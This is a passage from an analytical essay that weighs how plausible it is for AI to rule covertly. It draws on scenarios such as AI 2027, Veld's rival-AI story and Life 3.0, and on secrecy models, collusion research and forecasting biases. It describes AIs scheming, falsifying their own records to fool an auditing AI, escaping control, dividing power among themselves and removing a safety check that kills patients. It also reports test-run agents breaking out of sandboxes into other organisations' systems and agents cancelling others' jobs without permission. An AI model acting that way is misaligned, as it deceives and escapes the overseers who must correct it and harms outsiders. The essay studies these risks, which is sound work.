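4. If one side cheats partway through, the equipment it has already converted fights on the other side.
5. Once both sides have converted most of their equipment, Consensus-1 hunts for any data centres they have hidden.

The inspectors can confirm that a chip runs Consensus-1, but not what Consensus-1 wants.

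In *AI 2027*'s example, a side that cheats when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the converted 30% of its own equipment and all of its opponent's. If the cheating side started with *k* times as much computing as the other and has converted a share *r* of it, it keeps *k*(1 − *r*) and faces *kr* + 1. The table gives each side 100 units in the equal case, and 700 against 100 in the unequal one.

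| Share converted | Equal sides: cheat's own units against the rest | Stronger side cheats: its own units against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 against 100 | 700 against 100 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 490 against 310 |
| 50% | 50 against 150 | 350 against 450 |
| 90% | 10 against 190 | 70 against 730 |

The seven-to-one ratio comes from *AI 2027*, which gives American companies 70% of the world's AI computing in 2027 and China 10%. A side with that advantage would still have the larger share if it cheated before converting about 43% of its equipment. (This assumes that every AI gets the same use out of a chip, which is unlikely.)

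The stronger side's advantage is greatest before the replacement begins, so gradual conversion can't explain why that side would agree to start. It must expect more from a compromise than from a fight. Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* illustrates this with invented odds. If Agent-5 and its rival fight, there is a 50% chance that both are destroyed, a 40% chance that Agent-5 wins and a 10% chance that the rival wins. Any split that gives Agent-5 more than 40% of the prize and the rival more than 10% is therefore better for both than fighting. The weaker AI gets a share because it can still do enormous damage, for example by persuading China to bomb data centres.

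A good bargain is not enough if nobody can enforce it. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states may fight even when both would prefer a settlement, because a state that grows stronger later can't bind itself now to keep its word. Consensus-1 avoids this problem by replacing both parties, so they have to trust their successor rather than each other.

Gatlen doubts that the weaker AI could check the design. If Agent-5 is much more capable, it could hide something there that its rival would miss. An AI's values may also be so mixed up with the rest of its network that nobody can extract them and combine them with another's. Gatlen guesses, from intuition, that there is a 90% chance Agent-5 would need more than a year to transfer its values with over 99% accuracy.

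*AI 2027* concedes that this kind of design is impossible today, but argues that anyone who can make a superintelligence follow a written specification can also make it follow a treaty. That is reasonable within the story, since Agent-4 has already built a successor loyal to itself. But building a loyal AI is different from checking one that a more capable opponent helped build. The bargain is most believable between AIs of nearly equal ability, unlike the two in the race ending.

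### Veld's scenario

Steven Veld's *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* changes two premises of *AI 2027*, giving OpenBrain close American competitors and making Agent-4 resist being shut down. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gives up without a fight, which Kokotajlo now admits is a flaw. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent.

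Competition leads companies to release powerful AI sooner. NeuroMorph, under pressure to sell, releases an AI that a hospital network uses to update its medicine-dispensing software. The AI removes a safety check to make the software faster, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. As a result, people are already alarmed when a memo about Agent-4's scheming leaks in October 2027.

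The government also has another AI to consult. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris Labs, whose model, Elara-3, is mostly aligned. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to examine each other, and within a week they run hundreds of tests. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has altered its own records, and it points out everything suspicious in Elara-3's. The human scientists find the results ambiguous but think Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President shuts it down.

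By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. At DeepCent, the copy allies with the company's own AI, later renamed Deep-2. Each wants to use the other and then take power alone, so they mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout the company until neither can operate without the other. Deep-2 also steers Chinese experts towards the theory that Washington shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American dominance. As a result, the second opinion that ends Agent-4's influence in Washington has little effect in Beijing.

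China freezes Agent-4 too, but copies have already escaped to computers abroad. Agent-4 spreads itself across the internet and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, offering them protection from the United States. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, start using it.

In December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and the measured American response persuades them to negotiate. They offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone, Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

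Two AIs get three quarters of space even though they would probably lose a war. This is because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, while the two AIs don't care about those deaths. A rival that cares about people is easier to threaten, so an aligned AI might expose a hidden ruler and still have to make concessions to it.

Consensus-1 enforces the deal here too, but the AIs need nearly a year to produce enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies hope that hidden computing stays below 5%. The public sees an arms control treaty, and only the highest American officials know about the division of space.

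Humanity survives, so this outcome is far better than the race ending. Elara-3 later helps overthrow authoritarian governments, including China's, and the remaining countries join a world government led by the United States. Veld thinks the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war, and chose peace partly because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

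### How close the real developers are

The leading developers in late 2026 are about as closely matched as Veld imagined. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 17 November. The next day, the company's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's new model third with 61 points, two more than Anthropic's second-best model.

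Leads also disappear quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index on 27 October, Google's best listed model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50 points and the leader had 58. Three weeks later, Google's top score was 61.

Some of that gap came from the choice of tests. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had found the same model level with OpenAI's best on the previous version of the index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of tasks and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first. When the winner depends on the test, no company has a lead like the Omegas'.

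These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best AI to itself, as the Omegas do, wouldn't appear in them. The present gaps might grow quickly in an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research 25 times and DeepCent's 10 times in the summer of 2027. OpenBrain is only two calendar months ahead, but its lead grows each month by another 15 months of ordinary progress.

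Gatlen quotes a passage in which Scott Alexander defends the story's single American leader by arguing that a small lead makes rivals irrelevant. Gatlen replies that if a small lead makes Anthropic and Google DeepMind irrelevant, it should do the same to DeepCent, which has less computing power than OpenBrain.

The evidence on computing supports Gatlen's objection. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimate from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Both gaps are wider than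 the seven-to-one ratio in *AI 2027*, though they cover only one data centre and one chipmaker, not all of China, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia's chips.

An American AI's closest rivals are therefore more likely to be American. That could suit a hidden ruler, because a president can merge American companies by law, but not Chinese ones. Kastner's chief executive relies on this. But Google, Meta and xAI have enormous political influence, and Gatlen doubts that a government would anger them by handing everything to one competitor.

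### Whether AIs can work together

Experiments with current AI agents have had mixed results on how well they would cooperate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving several people who had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one agent acted for everybody, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the single agent generally did better.

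In the computing test, between 4 and 16 researchers had more work than their shared budget could cover. A single agent using Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30%, and only 7% without messages. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

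Agents like these would make poor conspirators, but their failures often had simple causes that an AI capable of running a government would presumably avoid. In a test where they arranged group meals and trips, the agent placing the order had usually been sent the relevant request but often hadn't yet received it when it acted. Making agents read their messages first fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs. At the clinic, better instructions raised the same model's success rate from about 70% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

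The single agent's advantage also gives rivals a reason to build something like Consensus-1, since one system serving both could waste less than two systems that keep negotiating. But the agents in the experiment never had to agree on who would control such a system, which is the hard part of the bargain in *AI 2027*.

### Exposure or collusion

Simple programs can already learn to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that language models could also reach high prices without being told to collude.

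Keeping prices high is much easier than dividing up the world. Pricing algorithms face the same situation thousands of times, and each can see what the other charged and punish the other in one round. An AI that betrays its partner during a takeover may leave the partner no chance to respond.

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can make collusion unlikely by using AIs with different designs, knowledge and tasks, and by limiting what they can tell each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that sufficiently intelligent AIs could probably coordinate so well that they would act as one. His argument concerns AIs that can reason reliably about each other's workings, and no experiment has tested it on such AIs. The agents in *Worse Together* are far from having that ability.

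A rival would often benefit from exposing a hidden ruler. After Elara-3 testifies against Agent-4, Elaris gets most of OpenBrain's computing power. DeepCent-2 has less to gain in *AI 2027*, because a warning about scheming AIs would make Beijing scrutinize DeepCent-2 more closely. An AI with nothing to hide is therefore a greater threat to a hidden ruler than another schemer is, even if it is no more capable.

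Real companies have made a modest start on this kind of mutual checking. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models and published their findings, including that several models tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Human researchers could understand those results, whereas Veld's scientists have to judge between two AIs that know far more than they do, and in Kastner's scenario the auditing AIs are too weak.

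Having more developers would make it more likely that at least one AI is honest, but also that at least one is scheming. If each of three companies independently had a 30% chance of producing an aligned AI, the chance of at least one aligned AI would be 66%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI would be 97%. The companies are not really independent, since they train on similar data and copy one another's methods. If a shared method fails, all three could produce misaligned AIs at once, and a government that compared their advice would have no honest AI to consult.

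## Keeping the arrangement secret

Even if a government has no honest AI to consult, its citizens might discover the arrangement. An engineer might talk to a reporter, or a clerk might copy a revealing file. The stories assume that such leaks don't happen, or don't matter, for as long as the hidden ruler needs. How plausible this is depends on what the ruler has to hide.

### Three kinds of secret

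The Omegas hide their AI, Prometheus, even from their own colleagues. In the Nautilus text, most people at the company think the team are dreamers decades away from general AI, and the Omegas have carefully encouraged this impression. Their families believe they are spending the launch weekend on a corporate retreat. Once Prometheus earns money, the team no longer has to ask the company's finance chief for funding.

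As the streaming site grows, people speculate that its owners have a powerful AI. The Omegas open a showy office in Manhattan, where newly hired spokespeople expand on the cover stories. The screenwriters and subcontractors, who each assume that others do most of the work, also make it look as though people create the programmes. Prometheus soon learns to simulate actors who look completely human, but the Omegas don't use them because that would reveal too much.

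Workers who have never heard of Prometheus, such as screenwriters, can't reveal it. The Manhattan Project, whose physicists Tegmark compares to the Omegas, also protected its secret by limiting what workers knew. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The American public learned of the project only after the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Soviet government knew much earlier because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies told it. The Omegas' chief executive also worries most about governments. He warns the team that a powerful government would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code.

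OpenBrain also hides its best AI at first, and the public learns of Agent-4 only through the leaked memo. But by mid-2028 anyone can use Agent-5, and only its goals are secret.

Asimov's Machines are public too, and only their choice of goals is secret. They have no human accomplices. Calvin works out the secret and tells Byerley. About five years later, in the story that frames *I, Robot*, she also tells a reporter, and Asimov doesn't mention any uproar.

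| Story | What stays hidden | From whom | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0* prelude | That Prometheus exists and one team controls the companies | Everyone outside the team, including its own employees | Prometheus itself, or papers that lead back to the team |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | That Agent-5 works for Agent-4's goals | OpenBrain, the government and the public | A reliable way to read an AI's goals |
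| "The Evitable Conflict" | That the Machines now choose humanity's goals | The public and nearly all officials | An admission by a Machine |

The Omegas have the hardest secret to keep, because a single member with a copy of Prometheus's growth plan could prove that the arrangement exists, and nobody could explain the plan away. A critic of Agent-5 can only point to advice that seems slanted, and a defender can reply that the advice was an honest mistake or was right.

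Asimov's Machines have the easiest secret to keep. They do the job people built them for, nearly everyone is better off, and no safety team is assigned to suspect them. OpenBrain has such a team, and it catches Agent-4.

An AI that hides its own aims also needs no human accomplices. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* argues from this that if a conspiracy would have been worth revealing and nobody has come forward, we have grounds to doubt it existed. The Omegas' conspiracy is quite defectible. Their chief executive chose them for their idealism, so the bribes and coups might disillusion them, and a defector could expect fame or a fortune from almost any government. Copies of Agent-5 share the same goal, so none of them gains by exposing the others.

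But outsiders can sometimes expose a hidden aim without a defector. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements taken while driving, which showed one model emitting up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception the following year. The researchers could measure the exhaust and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no similar test for whether a recommendation on missile defence serves the general who asked for it.

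Another weakness of a secret about aims is that people can act on suspicion alone. If two of the six committee members who voted to keep using Agent-4 had changed their minds, OpenBrain would have stopped using it, even without proof. The Omegas' secret is harder to keep, but it protects them better while it lasts, because nobody outside the team can vote on Prometheus without knowing about it.

### When a leak changes nothing

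In *AI 2027*, *The New York Times* publishes the memo under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns." Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the safety team. Foreign allies learn that Washington has been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after employees protest. It then tells the public that the company was out of control but that the government has now established proper oversight.

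This response calms people without showing whether the memo was right. Since the memo contains suspicions rather than proof, officials can treat it as a reason for more supervision, and the race with China gives them a reason not to stop. The leak also makes later warnings less effective. By 2028, people joke about the AI safety community because the disasters it predicted haven't happened. Some of its members admit they were wrong, and others can only repeat the same circumstantial arguments. Even suspicious people often soften after long conversations with Agent-5.

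Something a little like this has happened. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. A source told *The Verge* that the board never received such a letter. Outsiders couldn't tell which account was right, and OpenAI kept developing its models.

The Swiss company Crypto AG is a better match, although it has nothing to do with AI. It sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein, and they had many of the machines built so that the two agencies could read the messages. Customers knew and trusted the product, but only a few employees knew who owned the company and whose interests the machines served.

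Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He hadn't known about the scheme, but after his release he talked to reporters about his suspicions. *The Baltimore Sun* described the rigged machines in 1995. Several governments suspended their contracts, but others kept buying, and the CIA stayed in the business until 2018. Full proof came only in 2020, when *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained the CIA's own history of the operation.

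Crypto AG is good evidence that a front company can mislead governments for decades, even after a newspaper story about it. But its task was much smaller than the Omegas'. It sold one kind of product in a trade where secrecy is normal, and its owners were intelligence agencies protected by their own governments.

### How many people can know

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how long a secret lasts. Suppose *N* people know it, and each has a chance *p* of giving it away in any year, by accident or on purpose. The chance of exposure within *t* years is

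1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

The term (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that everybody keeps quiet for a year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person talks. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential converts that rate into a probability for the whole period.

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had revealed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. The lowest estimate comes from PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's staff had known about it for six years, which gives a *p* of about 4 in a million. He chose this assumption to favour the conspirators, because if more people kept the secret, each of them must have been less likely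 to reveal it.

The highest estimate is 60 times larger. It comes from a scandal over unreliable forensic work at the FBI, with 500 people and six years, and gives about 245 in a million. The choice between these estimates makes a great difference to the chance of exposure within five years:

| People who know | *p* = 4.09 in a million | *p* = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
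| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

Using the lower figure, Grimes calculates that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure, and 1,257 could do so for ten years.

The Omegas' secret looks safe only at first, because more people know part of it as their empire grows. The team is hand-picked, and employees who know nothing can't reveal it. But the lawyers must know that the companies are connected, and so must some of the people who pose as owners.

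The formula above works only if *N* stays the same. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, explains that if the number changes, the yearly rate has to be added up over time with an integral. Suppose 50 people know at the start, and the number rises steadily to 550 after five years. The chance of exposure is then about 0.6% with the lower *p* and 30% with the higher one. (The correction also removed an odd result. In the original paper, the total chance of exposure could fall as conspirators died, although a secret that has come out can't become secret again.)

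The model's main weakness is that Grimes fitted it only to secrets that came out. He acknowledges that this could make *p* too high, but thinks his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than make up for it. They may not, since nobody knows how many secrets have been kept. Suppose PRISM was one of ten similar programmes and the other nine are still secret. The chance of exposure within six years would then be 10% instead of 50%, and *p* would be about a seventh of his lowest estimate.

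A few large secrets have lasted long enough to be useful comparisons. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, by the end of the Second World War. The British public heard very little about its work until F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. With Grimes's lower value of *p*, a secret shared by 10,000 people would have about a 31% chance of lasting those 29 years. With his higher value, it would have almost no chance. It helped that most of the staff knew only their own part of the work. However, Moscow had known about the codebreaking since the war through a spy, John Cairncross.

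Grimes also assumes that a single leak ends a conspiracy, but his own cases show that this can take a long time. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic work over about five years, and they ignored him. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and its doctors published results in medical journals as it went on. The study ended only after a former employee, Peter Buxtun, took the story to the press in 1972.

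Finally, the formula covers only betrayal from inside. In Asimov's story no human is in on the secret at the start, so *N* is zero and the formula gives no chance of exposure, however much time passes, yet Calvin finds out. *N* is also zero for Agent-5, and close to zero for Kastner's chief executive, who may be the only person in his plot. When an AI keeps the secret, the danger is that outsiders will notice something, and no one has data to estimate how often they would.

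### Records that other people keep

The secrecy of the Omegas' ownership also depends on the firms that register their shell companies, because those firms keep files. In 2015 an anonymous source began sending the records of Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian firm that registered shell companies, to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The leaked records, known as the Panama Papers, contained 11.5 million documents about some 214,000 companies and other entities, going back to the 1970s. Iceland's prime minister, who had held an undeclared interest in an offshore company, left office within days of the first news stories in April 2016.

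The source didn't need to belong to any client's conspiracy, or even know that one existed. So for the Omegas, *N* should include everyone who can copy their registration agents' files. A leak like this might reveal that a film company, a battery maker and a news channel had the same hidden owner. It would not reveal Prometheus, but reporters would start asking what that owner had discovered.

In the same affair, however, more than 370 journalists worked on the documents for about a year without revealing the story early, and the source's identity is still unknown. Fairly large groups can keep quiet if they believe in what they are doing and have a date when they can talk, but the Omegas have no such date.

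### Who notices an AI

The closest thing to a test of whether AI can pass unnoticed in public took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that University of Zurich researchers ran dozens of AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, about 15 a day, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some claimed personal experience to support their arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and another that posed as a Black man who opposes Black Lives Matter.

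No forum user flagged the accounts during the experiment, according to Dataconomy. The moderators found out because the researchers told them, which Ho (2025) reports was a planned "disclosure step". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* that the company hadn't known either. If the researchers had kept quiet, the deception might never have come out.

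Reddit's software was better than its users at stopping the accounts. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that automatic spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users. The filters don't seem to have identified the accounts as AI, since nobody at Reddit drew that conclusion. Even so, losing three in five accounts within months would be too much for an AI that needs an identity to last for years.

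The experiment was also easier than secretly ruling the world. The researchers checked the comments before posting them, and anonymous commenters don't need tax returns or bank accounts. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the Omegas' use of invented people on Mechanical Turk than for their fake film studios.

In 2026, AI agents did things their developers didn't know about. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it couldn't identify the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI revealed the following week that the attack came from models it had been testing. They had left their test environment to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) says its own security team had also noticed the unusual activity.

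OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the organisations said they hadn't noticed. Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

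For about three months, neither the developer nor at least two of the victims knew what an AI had done. This makes the stories more plausible, since it means an AI can act in the world for a while without anyone noticing. But nobody was deliberately hiding anything. Anthropic blames a misconfigured test environment and found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. Once it started looking, it used existing records to identify all three incidents within two days. An AI that ruled secretly but left similar records could be discovered whenever someone had a reason to read them.

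Both companies chose to publish what they had found, although Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI named its models. These cases can't show how often companies find something similar and say nothing, because only disclosed incidents can be counted. Grimes's scandals have the same bias.

The EU's AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

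Lawyers disagree about whether the rules apply, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. The Omegas would argue that this exemption covers Prometheus, which they never release. But a regulator can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists, and the Commission knew about these incidents because the companies announced them.

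## How far a detailed story is evidence

The evidence on shell companies, voters and leaks helps readers judge individual steps in a story about AI ruling in secret. Readers also have to judge the whole sequence, and a detailed sequence tends to seem more likely than it is.

### Why detail persuades

The probability that two claims are both true is never greater than the probability of either claim. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) how easily people break this rule. They described Linda, a 31-year-old former philosophy student who cares about discrimination and social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer was chosen by 85% of the students, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

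Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and professional forecasters made it too. At a congress in Istanbul in 1982, one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. The first group's question also covered a break for any other reason, so its average should have been at least as high as the second group's.

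Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many people take "probable" to mean something like "believable", in which case choosing the feminist bank teller is not a mistake in arithmetic. Wording does affect how often people make the error. In a question about men who had had heart attacks, Tversky and Kahneman found that 65% of people made it when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they thought about 100 men. Counting cases also helps with forecasts. A reader can imagine 100 futures and ask in how many of them an AI becomes the government's main adviser, and then in how many of those the AI is also hiding its goals.

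Fiction adds another bias, which Nick Bostrom called "good-story bias" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. People learn much of what they think about the future from films and novels, so he argued that they should suspect they overestimate how likely futures that make good stories are. Sudden extinction, he wrote, may be much more likely than human heroes winning a war against robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

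Covert rule makes a good story mainly when somebody finds out. In "The Evitable Conflict", Calvin works out what the Machines are doing, and in "AI 2027", a researcher leaks the memo about Agent-4. A novelist would have little to write about if nobody suspected the secret, or if the AI spent six months gaining a minister's trust and then lost the contract to a cheaper product. Good-story bias can therefore make readers overestimate both the chance that an AI will try to rule secretly and the chance that someone will notice.

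Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) concerns people who start a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. A screenwriter invented those futures, so they are not observations of anything. Yet people who know this still start from the films and adjust. Yudkowsky adds that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, while a storyteller has to choose one each time.

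*AI 2027* falls between the two. Its writers meant it as a forecast, but they had to choose one outcome at every step except the fork between its two endings.

### Multiplying the steps

A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose a story has eight independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all eight happen is 0.8^8, or about 17%. If each step has a 90% chance, it is about 43%.

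The obvious reply is that nobody needs this exact story to come true. An AI might come to rule through companies, through advice to officials or through a loyal president. If three independent routes each have a 17% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.17)³ ≈ 0.42 (using the unrounded 16.8%)

These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Both calculations also depend on independence, which is doubtful in each case.

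The steps in a story usually share causes. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly, which gives each step a 95% chance, or slowly, which gives each step a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all eight is now about 35%, twice the earlier figure. One step can also make another less likely. A leaked memo and a trusting government may each be likely, but a trusting government is less likely after a leak.

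The proper method is to estimate each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, which people find hard. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won it the next year. One result can't refute a 2% forecast, but a candidate who has survived three stages has shown he is stronger than he looked, so his chances at the fourth should rise. The forecaster also chooses the number of stages, and can make a future look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one moderate odds.

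Like the steps, the routes are not independent. Suppose all three require an AI that can plan far better than people, and there is a 40% chance that anyone builds one soon. If each route would then have a 42% chance of succeeding, each still has about a 17% chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 32%, compared with 42% if the routes were independent, and adding more routes could never raise it above 40%.

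Some routes exclude each other, which raises the chance that at least one happens. Agent-5 can rule only if developers fail to control AI, while Kastner's chief executive can rule only if they succeed. If two routes each have a 17% chance and can't both happen, the chance that one of them happens is 34%, slightly more than the 31% for independent routes.

### How five people wrote *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland described the work on the scenario in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). He wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging.

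They wrote the story one period at a time. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played governments, companies and AIs and decided what each would do next. The group has run its exercise for more than 200 people, including policymakers, according to a profile listed by SHRM, an American human-resources association.

This work should have removed many mistakes. An exercise can reveal a move the writers overlooked, and a specialist who reads a draft can tell them that a data centre takes longer to build than they assumed. But these checks can't make eight uncertain steps certain. Players also know they are in an exercise about dangerous AI, and someone playing the president won't have to face voters afterwards.

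Lifland says he and his co-writers tried to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They chose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, then filled in details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving the particular goals of their misaligned AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because any exact guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

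Always choosing the most likely event would have caused another problem. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, but there is about a 67% chance that it happens at least once in three years. A story made only of best guesses would therefore have far too few surprises. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few as well, though each added surprise would have given critics something to attack.

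Covert rule lasts about two and a half years in the race ending, but Lifland says the team didn't think much about the exact timing and that the AI would lose little by waiting. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and recalls that many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the story. So the race ending is weak evidence about how long covert rule might last or how it would end.

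A finished story is also hard to revise. The team could easily adjust its computing figures, but moving the arrival of advanced AI to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the text. Lifland says that the separate forecasts of timing and speed came fairly late and mainly explained the team's reasoning. They did influence the spacing of the milestones, but the story and the forecasts are not independent pieces of evidence, even where they agree.

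### The record so far

Dated predictions can make a story somewhat more credible. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what happened. They concluded in February that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most other predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
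|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% at the start, so models had made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published the individual results, and the test scores are public.

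In July they revised the overall figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it between 70% and 90%.

A slower pace delays the story without changing the order of events. The scenario was published in April 2025 and places some events 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of the predicted speed, those events would take about 32 months and happen in December 2027, while at 75% they would take 28 months and happen in August 2027.

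The group's forecasts also changed. One milestone they follow is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The table gives the dates by which each forecaster thought this had a 50% chance of happening, using the August update and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
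|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

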